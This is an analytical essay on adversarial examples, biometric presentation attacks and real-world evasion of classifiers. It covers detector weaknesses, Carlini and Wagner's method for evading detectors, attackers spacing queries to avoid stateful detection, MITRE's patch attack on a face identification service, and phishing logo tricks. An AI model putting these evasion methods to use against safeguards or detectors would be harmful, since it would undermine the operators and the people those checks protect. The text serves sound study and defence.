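A related result holds for error regions of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about bell curves, and needs no assumption about the model. It also applies to pictures that are already noisy, as a shop camera's may well be at night. The problem is hard to remove, because guaranteeing a typical distance of 1 to the nearest error when σ is 0.1 would require an error rate in noise of about one in 10²³.

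This suggests that if a model makes ordinary mistakes, an attacker can usually cause others with a small change to the input, and that the two kinds of mistake need not look different. It doesn't show how small the change would be for sunglasses, which aren't Gaussian noise.

### Photographs that fool models unaided

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that fool image classifiers. They downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, discarded every one that a standard classifier got right, and picked clear ones from the rest by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs and kept 80. Another classifier, not used in the selection, got about 2% of the final set right, while the researchers estimate that people get about 90%. Classifiers labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx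 and a fox squirrel in successive frames.

Whoever photographed the dragonflies wasn't trying to fool a classifier, but the researchers chose the pictures because they do fool one. That choice could make them adversarial examples on Goodfellow's broad reading of "designed", which covers his apple in a mesh bag. An attacker could choose one of these photographs for the same reason and submit it to a service that sorts wildlife pictures. The file would be identical to one the photographer might upload in good faith, so an operator would need evidence from outside the file to tell the two uploads apart.

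These particular photographs are now much less of a problem. The best model compared in *DINOv3* (2025) scored 89.0% on them, about equal to the human estimate. On a standard test of common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, the DINOv3 model had an error score of 19.6, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor.

Other models have their own weaknesses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on image damage that can occur without an attacker. On one set of questions, severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.6 percentage points across the main group of nine models, while mild glass blur, which looks far less serious, lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging or warping the picture could lower accuracy by up to 34 points. Flipping it upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at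 their most severe.

In these results, how bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. A model's mistake on a picture that looks fine therefore does not by itself give an operator good reason to suspect tampering.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Today's leading models still make errors like these, but less often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

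The weaker models were much less consistent. Across all 18 models, the share of families a model could solve given several chances was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share it solved reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the questions aren't a fair sample of easy questions, and the scores probably exaggerate how often a user would meet such an error. For an operator, how the model fails matters more than how often. If a slight rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one, the pair looks just like an adversarial example under the small-change definition, even if the user only happened to phrase the question differently. A model can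 also answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, and nothing in the prompt can explain that difference.

### Detectors and attackers who know about them

Ordinary errors can thus look like designed ones, but software might still recognise the designed ones by features people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors proposed over the previous year. Some were neural networks trained to spot adversarial examples, while others ran statistical tests on the picture or on the classifier's internal activity. Carlini and Wagner tried them against attackers who didn't know a detector was there and attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

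One detector was a classifier with an extra category, "adversarial", trained on examples. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger. On small colour photographs, even against the unaware attacker, it had to flag 40% of ordinary pictures to catch 70% of adversarial ones.

The informed attacker changes the calculation so that it covers the detector as well. In one case, Carlini and Wagner looked for the altered picture x′ that minimises

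‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))

where the first term keeps x′ close to the original x, ℓ is low when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, ℓ₂ is low when the detector sees nothing wrong, and c sets the balance. Whatever feature the detector measures becomes one more thing for the attacker to optimise. The detector in this case flagged pictures that were untypical of their label. On colour photographs there was nothing to get around, because 80% of the adversarial pictures already scored as more typical than the originals.

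The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers disagreed. On colour photographs, it caught 95% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first attack designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack's loss function and fooled the detector 98% of the time. The changes to colour photographs had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but remained invisible. A detector can therefore look strong merely because nobody has yet found the right attack.

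Five of the ten detectors gave no protection against an informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple pictures. Carlini and Wagner concluded that "there are no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images". Their conclusion describes what researchers had found by 2017 and doesn't prove that no such property exists.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

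Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a proof that helps explain these failures. Suppose a detector is reliable up to distance ε, meaning that it accepts the original picture x and labels it correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects any altered version within ε. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2, with no option to reject.

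The classifier receives an altered picture x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that picture. The search must succeed, because x itself is in range. Any picture it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector's label for it is correct. The search may take impossibly long, so nobody would build this classifier, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

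This gives a way to check claims about detectors. Researchers know roughly how well the best classifiers resist small changes, so a detector that implies a far better classifier is suspect. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. One detector's reported accuracy was 75% against changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier that is 75% accurate against changes of up to 1.45. The best known classifier reached only 30%. Weak tests are a much more likely explanation than breakthroughs. Most of the papers reported only tests with fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

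The proof does not cover the printed frames. It relies on a measure of distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Patches are usually measured by counting adjoining pixels, which doesn't have that property. Detecting computed frames could therefore be easier than detecting invisible changes. Thick frames in blotchy colours are conspicuous, but people also buy conspicuous glasses because they like them, and a computed pattern can resemble real eyewear.

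### What detectors offer now

Recent papers take the informed attacker as the standard test. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *USAD* (2026) both use attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *USAD*'s detector compares sets of pictures, which may suit a busy online service, but E walks up to the door only once. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for vision-language models, gives the attacker the model and the detection method but, in one of its tests, not the particular clean pictures that the detector uses for comparison. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which trains a separate network to check the classifier's answers, accepts that detection can be as hard as robust classification when the attacker knows everything. Detectors are tested more honestly than they were in 2017, but the basic difficulty that Carlini and Wagner found remains.

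Even a detector that withstood every attack would produce many false alarms if attacks were rare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold so that about 2% of clean pictures trigger an alarm, and tests the detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures. If only one picture in 10,000 were adversarial and the detector caught them all, a million pictures would produce 100 real detections and nearly 20,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

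Moreover, the operator wants to know whether someone attacked the system, but such a detector only looks for signs of computation. It would not flag B or C, because nobody computed anything, even though C is trying to get past a ban. It would flag an engineer testing E's door with a computed pattern, and it might flag D, depending on the pattern.

### Evidence around the input

Some attacks leave evidence in the series of queries used to design the input, even though each query may look innocent alone. An attacker who can't see inside a model can submit a picture, look at the answer, change the picture slightly and try again, which produces a long run of near-copies. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a detector that looks for such runs. It stores recent queries as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar-looking pictures, and raises an alarm if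 a new query's average distance from its nearest neighbours in the store is too small. The threshold is set so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if someone submitted them all in random order.

Real traffic is less varied than a shuffled training set. A fixed camera facing an empty corridor sends almost the same picture all night, and someone whose upload keeps failing may retry it ten times. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that detectors that compare queries one by one can raise false alarms when harmless queries are unexpectedly similar. It also describes attackers who adjust the size and direction of their steps to keep successive queries just far enough apart to avoid detection. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the 2019 detector caught only a small share of an attack's queries because it cleared its store after each alarm. A patient attacker with several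 accounts could therefore continue the attack.

Defenders have since improved their methods. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an attack built to evade such detectors still succeeds against the paper's own, but only by adding a lot of noise, "which defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack". The noise defeats the purpose only if the attacker has to keep the change invisible, and E doesn't have to, since E wears brightly patterned frames.

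Query records are also useless when the attacker doesn't need to query the system. Sharif and colleagues' repeated queries to Face++ could have left a trail, but they designed their printed frames using a copy of the network. If E has a copy of the door's software, the company records nothing until E arrives. The door log may then be a better clue, if it shows that the employee whose face E matched was already inside the building.

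## Intent, and how biometric standards define an attack

A door log helps with E because it is evidence of what E was trying to do. Biometric engineers also use intent to define an attack. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint series of standards, numbered 30107, on attempts to fool biometric sensors. Under these standards, wearing the same pair of sunglasses can be an attack for one person and not for another, depending on what each intends.

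### A presentation with a goal

A presentation is the act of putting a face, finger or other body feature in front of a biometric sensor. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines a presentation attack as one made "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". A bona fide presentation is one made without that goal, so every presentation falls under one of the two definitions.

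An attempt doesn't have to succeed to count as an attack. E has made one even if the frames fail to open the door, and Goodfellow's definition of an adversarial example doesn't require success either. Nor does an attacker need special equipment. *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024), a set of slides by the head of the responsible ISO/IEC working group, lists finding a look-alike and turning away from the standard pose among the ways to attack a face recognition system.

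The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes two kinds of attacker. An impostor wants the system to recognise them as someone else, and a concealer wants the system not to recognise them as anyone enrolled in it. E is an impostor, while B, C and D are concealers. A, who only wanted less glare, makes a bona fide presentation. The standard applies the strong word "subversive" to both kinds of attacker, including B, who is shopping for shampoo.

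The related vocabulary standard, which Busch quotes, describes the concealer as someone trying to avoid a match with their own record. The difference could matter to D. If D's frames make the software mistake D for another protester on file, D has avoided a match with D's own record, but the system has still matched D to someone in its records.

The series covers only what a person presents to a working sensor. It does not cover replacing the camera, and Ngan and colleagues also treat a fake video fed directly into the software as a different kind of attack.

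### The operator's policy as the measure

An older wording describes an attack as a presentation made "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". Ngan and colleagues quoted it in NIST's 2023 test report, and it still appears in the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), which covers testing. Both wordings require intent, but they differ on what the person must intend to interfere with.

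Suppose C doesn't know that the casino uses face recognition and wears sunglasses only to get past the guards. C has no goal of interfering with a biometric system, so under the newer wording C's presentation is bona fide. But C intends to get around the ban. If the ban is part of the policy the system enforces, C is an attacker under the older wording, which seems closer to what a casino would want. B may be an attacker only under the newer wording. B means to interfere with the recognition, but if the shop has no rule about customers' faces, it is hard to say what policy B interferes with.

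Under the older wording, an operator can change who counts as an attacker by changing its policy. If the shop adopted a policy that its cameras must be able to recognise every customer, B would become an attacker without doing anything differently. But if B had never heard of the policy, it would be odd to say that B intended to interfere with it.

The definition of a bona fide presentation used to depend on policy too. *Biometric Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) quotes the earlier version, under which people had to use the sensor "in the fashion intended by the policy of the biometric system". Under that definition, some presentations were neither bona fide nor attacks. Suppose A works behind E's door and keeps sunglasses on because A hasn't noticed the sign telling employees to take them off. A's presentation isn't bona fide, because A didn't follow the policy, but it isn't an attack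 either, because A has no wish to interfere. The 2023 definition counts it as bona fide.

### What a detector can't see

A's presentation in front of the sign is non-conformant, meaning it doesn't follow the system's rules for how to present a face. People also make non-conformant presentations when they look down at a phone or stand too far away. In ordinary biometric tests, ISO/IEC attributes such errors to a lack of knowledge, experience or guidance rather than to intent, but a concealer can do the same things on purpose.

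ISO/IEC acknowledge the difficulty in notes to their definitions. According to one note, biometric systems can be unable to tell an attack from a non-conformant presentation. According to another, presentation attack detection "cannot infer the biometric capture subject's intent". Yet the entry containing that second note defines detection as automatically telling bona fide presentations from attacks, and intent is the only difference between them.

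In practice, detectors check for things that usually accompany the intent to attack, such as the edge of a printed photograph, or for signs of life such as a pulse. Checking for an object works well when it has few innocent uses, as with a picture of another person's face, which people rarely hold up to a camera by accident.

Makeup is harder because many genuine users wear it. Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020), in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, distinguish people who wear it innocently from people who use it to look like someone enrolled in the system. Checking for a living person can't separate the two groups, since both are alive. Their detector compares two face images, and they trained it on computer-generated examples of makeup that imitates a target. It might catch someone made up to resemble an employee, but it isn't designed to catch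 a person who uses makeup to look like nobody in particular.

Researchers sometimes write as if an object were itself an attack. *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM* (2025) lists facial accessories, makeup and natural facial hair among presentation attacks. This is a fair list of things an attacker might use, but an operator who treated it as a list of attacks would have to count A's sunglasses and every customer's beard as attacks.

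### Two error rates

The standards define two error rates for a detector. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks the detector passes as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations it flags as attacks. As with face matching, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Ngan and colleagues suggest that an automatic border gate, where attacks are rare and long queues are a problem, might be set to keep the BPCER low, while a bank might care more about the APCER.

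Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack, and an ISO/IEC example shows why. Two detectors each face ten types of attack, with 100 attempts of each type. The first detector stops every attempt of nine types and none of the tenth, while the second stops 85% of each type. The first has the better overall rate, 90% against 85%, but once attackers discover the tenth type, they can get past it every time.

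They also warn against carrying a result over from one test to another. An attacker can make a fake finger from so many materials and mixtures that no laboratory could test them all. A more skilled tester may get more attacks through with the same material, and a different laboratory may not be able to reproduce the result.

A laboratory can calculate these rates only because it already knows which presentations to call attacks, and an operator outside the laboratory doesn't have those labels. When a tester asks a volunteer to put on a mask, the laboratory labels the picture an attack because of the mask and the role the tester assigned, even though the volunteer may have no wish to fool anyone.

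### Masks in NIST's 2023 test

The largest published NIST test of this kind dates from 2023, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest. In it, Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures and videos of nine types of attack and about 21,000 of bona fide presentations. The software worked from existing images and could not prompt anyone to blink or turn their head. All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, but only 27 also checked for evasion.

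The table shows the lowest APCER that any algorithm achieved on still pictures with the BPCER held at 1%. The best algorithm varies from row to row.

| Type of attack | Looking for impersonation | Looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, undisclosed | 7% | 13% |
| 2, undisclosed | Not tested | 12% |
| 3, flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| 4, undisclosed | 13% | 62% |
| 5, undisclosed | Not tested | 0% |
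| 6, protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| 7, undisclosed | 1.2% | 14% |
| 8, printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| 8, the same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| 9, undisclosed | Not tested | 5.2% |

NIST named only the attack types that several developers could detect well, partly to stop developers tuning their software to the rest. It did not say whether any of the others involved glasses. No algorithm caught all the types, as Ngan points out in NIST's *What’s Wrong With This Picture?*.

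Evasion was harder for the software to detect than impersonation, which is a problem for a casino trying to stop C. The best evasion detector missed 62% of Type 4 attacks, while the best impersonation detector missed 13%. Some of that gap may reflect the smaller number of evasion algorithms, but Ngan and colleagues found the same general pattern across attacks used in both tasks. Printed photographs and screens also became harder to detect once cropping hid the frame and the attacker's hands. The detectors had probably relied partly on those clues, which E's frames wouldn't provide.

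Type 6 differs from the other types because its 1,209 pictures show people in ordinary surgical and fabric masks, without facial features printed on them. By September 2023, when NIST published the report, millions of people had worn such masks for their health, and NIST had measured how much they interfered with face matching. In this report, NIST counted the masks as attacks, and two algorithms from the same developer detected every one at the 1% setting.

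That result shows that the software was very good at finding masks. It couldn't show that the software recognised intent, because a patient in a surgical mask looks the same as a concealer in one. The patient's presentation is bona fide under the ISO definition, so flagging it would be an error, yet NIST's test counted flagging the same kind of picture as a success. The test is still useful to an operator who wants everyone to uncover their face, whatever their reason for covering it, but that operator is enforcing a rule about masks and doesn't need to accuse anyone of an attack.

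### Newer results

More recent figures come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a US government test of software that checks people's identity online. Biometric Update reports that the Department of Homeland Security runs it with the Transportation Security Administration and NIST. Its third phase tested presentation attack detection and, according to SC Media, included impersonation with masks or digital displays, so it is more relevant to E than to the concealers.

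The results appeared in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which only analyse the picture. Eight of the passive systems had an acceptable BPCER, but only Paravision's had an acceptable APCER. It missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Idemia's active system missed 3.3% of attacks, flagged 4.8% of genuine users and took an average of 23 seconds per check. An active system from Identy.io missed no attacks but flagged 6% of genuine users, just over the rally's limit of 5%.

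*DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) describes a second rally with tougher datasets and plans for a third that would publish results under the companies' names. NIST has also continued to test software for detecting morphs, photographs that blend two or more people's faces, and last updated the accuracy summary in *FATE MORPH* in January 2026. But the 30107 series doesn't cover morphs submitted at enrollment, and those results don't include tests of sunglasses.

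Even the newer tests may overstate how well the software works if people use it in worse conditions. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive detectors on 634 paid volunteers, all of them genuine. The vendors had set their software to flag about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine detectors flagged fewer than 3% of them on each of three phones. When volunteers took their own pictures with an app, four did, and in dim light only one did. On one phone, a detector that had flagged nobody in office light flagged 66% of people in dim light.

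Under their "failure is suspicious" policy, Howard and colleagues counted a person as flagged when a detector gave no answer. A bank might sensibly do the same and ask the customer to try again. But the operator chooses this policy, and it treats a badly lit customer as a suspected attacker even though the software has found no sign of an attack.

### When attacks are rare

Like the detectors of adversarial pictures, a presentation attack detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one with an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 1% checks a million presentations, of which 1,000 are attacks. It catches 95% of the attacks, or 950, and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000 presentations, or 9,990. The share of alarms that are real attacks is therefore

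950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

and about ten out of every eleven people flagged have done nothing wrong.

The next table repeats the calculation with the rally's error rates, rounding Paravision's BPCER up to 0.5%. The calculation assumes each system would do as well outside the test as it did during the test.

| System | Attacks flagged | Genuine users flagged | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
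| Example (APCER 5%, BPCER 1%) | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Paravision | 983 | 4,995 | 16.4% |
| Idemia | 967 | 47,952 | 2.0% |
| Identy.io | 1,000 | 59,940 | 1.6% |

Identy.io's system catches every attack, but a smaller share of its alarms are correct than for any other system, because it screens so many more genuine people. Poor light would also lower the share of correct alarms for the first detector. Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical detector that flags 1.4% of genuine users in office light would flag 5.4% in dim light. At that rate, only about 1.7% of the alarms in the example would be real attacks.

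How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system asks for another picture, 9,990 people lose a few seconds each. If staff record every alarm as a security incident, they will file about ten false reports for each true one.

The 50 missed attacks also matter, especially when attackers can try again. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) notes that someone attacking an online identity check can try repeatedly in private and at little cost. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts with the same mask aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or, if the attacker learns from each failure, higher.

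### How well intent separates the five cases

Intent separates A from B, which measuring their identical pictures can't do. Judging by intent also makes E an attacker whether or not the door opens. But it groups B, C and D together, because all three want the system not to recognise them. The ISO definition therefore doesn't distinguish C, who is breaking a ban, from B, who has every right to be in the shop.

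There is a good engineering reason to ignore intent. A company testing a detector wants to know whether the software detects a hidden face, and the wearer's right to enter the building doesn't affect that. The word "attack" causes trouble when someone copies it from a test report into an incident log or a complaint to the police, where most readers will take it as an accusation.

People can also have more than one reason for wearing sunglasses. Suppose A finds the sun too bright but is also glad that the shop's cameras may not recognise A. ISO/IEC refer to "the goal" of interfering with the system but don't say whether it has to be the only goal or the main one. If any wish to go unrecognised were enough, many people who wore a mask for their health and enjoyed the anonymity would count as attackers. If interference had to be the only goal, C could avoid being classed as an attacker by choosing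 a sunny day, when C would have another reason to wear sunglasses.

A more workable test is whether the person would still have worn the glasses if there had been no camera. A would have, so the presentation isn't an attack, even though A is pleased to go unrecognised. B wouldn't have, so B's presentation is an attack. The test fails when someone has two reasons, each sufficient on its own. A banned gambler with sensitive eyes, for example, would have worn dark glasses anyway but also counts on them to fool the camera. Most people would probably still call that an attack.

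Knowing the effect of the glasses is different from having that effect as a goal. A may have read that sunglasses make face recognition less reliable and wear them anyway, just as a cyclist wears a helmet knowing it will flatten their hair.

The classification also depends on whose intent counts. Suppose a shop sells glasses frames with a computed pattern, and someone buys a pair because they like the colours. The designer meant the pattern to fool a model, so a picture of the wearer could count as an adversarial example under Goodfellow's definition. The wearer has no such goal, so the presentation is bona fide under the ISO definition. An operator who found the pattern would have good evidence of the designer's intent but weaker evidence of the wearer's.

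Operators usually have to infer the wearer's intent from behavior, such as whether someone in dark glasses takes them off when a guard asks. Suppose 1,000 people arrive at a casino in sunglasses, and ten of them are trying to evade a ban. If eight of those ten refuse to take their glasses off, along with 2% of everyone else, the guard gets about 28 refusals. In this invented example, a refusal raises the chance that a person is evading a ban from 1% to about 29%. Most of those who refuse would still have some other reason, such as an eye condition or a dislike of being photographed.

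The best evidence of C's intent is the ban, since a banned person in dark glasses has an obvious motive. But the casino can connect the ban to C only after it has identified C, and the sunglasses may have prevented that. Unless someone recognises C in another way, the casino's records won't distinguish C from other customers in sunglasses.

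## How deployed systems are evaded in practice

Since intent is hard to establish, an operator might look at technique instead, though technique can mislead. D's eyeglass frames look more like an attack than B's sunglasses do, because a computed pattern is unlikely to be an accident. But people who evade working AI systems for profit seem to need little knowledge of machine learning, and companies testing their own products made some of the most skilled attempts on record.

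### A month of phishing pages

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for computed attacks in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter a model's output, and it was used to design the printed frames of 2016. Phishing pages imitate the website of a bank or another known brand to steal passwords. The detector ran several image classifiers on a screenshot of each page, for instance to identify its logo or find a form, and combined their results into a score. It blocked or allowed most pages automatically and sent the uncertain ones to human analysts.

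The researchers focused on the 40 sites that phishers imitated most, and started with 9,174 pages that the detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Two of them went through about 4,600 of these, looking for pages that could be adversarial examples, and stopped when they had 100. The pages they discarded were simply unlike anything in the training data, often because a site had a new logo. Many of the 100 used more than one trick.

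| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text on a page. One page in the sample asked for a "Passwrd". (Apruzzese and colleagues name masking among the most common tricks, but it comes last in their own count.)

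Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers had probably not computed gradients, because low-effort methods worked well enough, but they acknowledged that the only way to be certain would be to ask the phishers. Near the end of their 2023 presentation of the work, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The sample was drawn from pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss any page with changes computed well enough to make the detector confident that the page was harmless. The researchers also chose their 100 pages by eye, which favours changes that people can see. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common and sometimes work, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone uses sophisticated ones.

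Later papers haven't filled the gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It takes this point from earlier work led by Apruzzese, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds the plausible explanation that outsiders usually can't see inside such a detector or send it test queries.

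An attacker can also search for a weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. Attackers who don't compute gradients therefore include both a phisher who blurs a logo by hand and someone who runs an automated search overnight.

Evading a system can also take skills other than machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 competition in which contestants rewrote the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries, but they relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work and submitted their last attempt on the final day of the 42-day contest. The fourth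 team made 9,982 queries, mostly automated, and probably spent little human effort. An operator who assumed that more queries meant more skill would rank these two teams in the wrong order.

### MITRE's incidents and exercises

The same phishing pages appear as an incident in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The ATLAS entry cites the paper and gives the same counts for all 11 tricks, so it is not independent evidence. It is dated December 2022, when the paper came out, although the pages are from July. It calls the pages adversarial examples, while Apruzzese and colleagues thought they had little in common with the gradient-based kind. The entry adds that the altered logos fooled the model that detects brand imitation, but other parts of the system still flagged the pages.

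MITRE's own attack on a commercial face identification service, which it dates to 2020, took far more expertise. *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an earlier version of the catalogue, describes the steps. MITRE's team used a valid account to find out which people the service could identify, and built a substitute model from openly available data. They used the substitute to compute a pattern for a physical patch that, like the 2016 frames, was meant to work from more than one view. They then submitted images containing the patch to the real service, which returned the wrong identity they had chosen. The entry gives no success rate, so it is hard to tell how reliable the patch was.

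This is close to what E attempts at the office door, but MITRE lists it as an exercise because its own team ran it as a test. It lists the blurred logos as an incident because real criminals used them, and the skill involved in either case doesn't affect the label.

PromptRiskDB's *Evade AI Model*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS material on evasion, lists five incidents and 12 exercises. Several of the exercises used computed inputs, including one in which Kaspersky's researchers attacked their company's own malware detector. None of the incident descriptions mentions criminals computing an input from the target model's internals or its answers. This suggests that criminals rarely compute inputs this way, but the list may be skewed because companies like to publicise their exercises, criminals don't submit case studies, and a computed attack that nobody noticed would be missing.

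Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California under stolen identities. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the same wig for the selfie required by the identity service ID.me. He received at least $3.4 million and was later sentenced to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. The face comparison may not have made any error, since the same man was in both pictures. The check on the licence failed. A definition of attack that requires a misclassified face would exclude this case, which is one of the best-documented frauds against a face recognition system.

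Starting in 2018, two people in China deceived the face recognition service of a Shanghai tax office. They bought modified phones, stolen identity details and photographs of faces, turned the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and used an app to feed the videos to the software in place of the camera's picture. They then issued false invoices through a shell company and collected $77 million. A MITRE fact sheet calls this an "adversarial attack", although the fraudsters apparently bought most of what they needed and MITRE doesn't describe them computing a pattern to fool the recognition model.

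### Game characters, traffic cones and misspellings

Some evasions take no technical skill at all, and people disagree about whether they are attacks.

In July 2025, when the UK began to enforce age checks for adult content online, users of the chat platform Discord reported passing its face check by pointing the camera at Sam Porter Bridges, the hero of the video game *Death Stranding*. They used the game's photo mode to open his mouth when the check required it. Reports in 2026 described children who got through with drawn-on facial hair. Both tricks led the software to judge the user to be older than they were. If the user was a child, this harmed the child, whom the check was supposed to protect, and the platform, which had a legal duty to keep children out. It is harder to say who was harmed if the user was an adult who didn't want to hand over a face scan. Press coverage mostly treated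 the game trick as a workaround, not a security incident.

The trick also shows that a product can lag well behind the best software, since one detector in NIST's 2023 test had caught every printed photo and screen that wasn't zoomed in.

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped with their hazard lights on and stayed there until someone removed the cone. This disrupted the companies' service and held up passengers and anyone stuck behind. Waymo called it vandalism and said it would notify the police, a serious accusation but not one that implies a software breach. The cars may not have made a mistake, since there really was a cone in front of the sensors, and a car designed to be cautious probably should stop for an object its software can't interpret. Like knocking over the stop sign,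 placing a cone requires no knowledge of the model.

Coded spelling is the most common of the three. After Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders in 2012, some users switched to misspellings such as "thyghgapp" for "thigh gap". By 2022, TikTok users were writing "unalive" for "kill" because they believed the platform suppressed posts with the ordinary word. If a filter looks for a particular word, a new spelling gets past it until the platform updates its list. Posts that encourage self-starvation can harm the people who read them. Someone who writes "unalive" to talk about a friend's suicide, by contrast, may only be avoiding a filter that would have been wrong to remove the post. Platforms usually handle both as content moderation rather than logging them as security incidents.

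### What research threat models leave out

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that research papers give attackers too much power and defenders too little. Attackers typically get full access to the model or unlimited queries, while defenders have to protect the model in isolation, as if no other part of the system could detect an attack.

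Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper about hospital records. In it, a nurse or doctor wants to look up a patient's file without good reason, and makes other requests to hide this from software that flags unusual access. The paper assumes that the attacker can see inside the detection model. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get that access, and point out that IT staff who could help could also bypass the detector altogether. The attacker also has to know which records other staff have been viewing. Even the version with partial knowledge assumes that the attacker knows of about 24,700 of the roughly 82,500 requests made in a week, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would know of 140. The gap is very large, although the comparison is a little unfair because one patient can generate many requests and staff also see what their colleagues do.

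Facebook's spam defences, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe them, have three layers that come before the classifier that checks a post's content. The first checks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual patterns of activity. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which part of the system caught it, and the first layer makes it difficult to send thousands of test queries. A picture computed to fool the content classifier doesn't help the spammer if Facebook blocks the account before it can post.

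This argument works well for Facebook but less well for E's door, where there may be nothing behind the camera except a lock. It also depends on the other layers continuing to work. Researchers who test the model under the worst conditions are studying what happens when those layers fail. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't tell an operator how likely the attack is.

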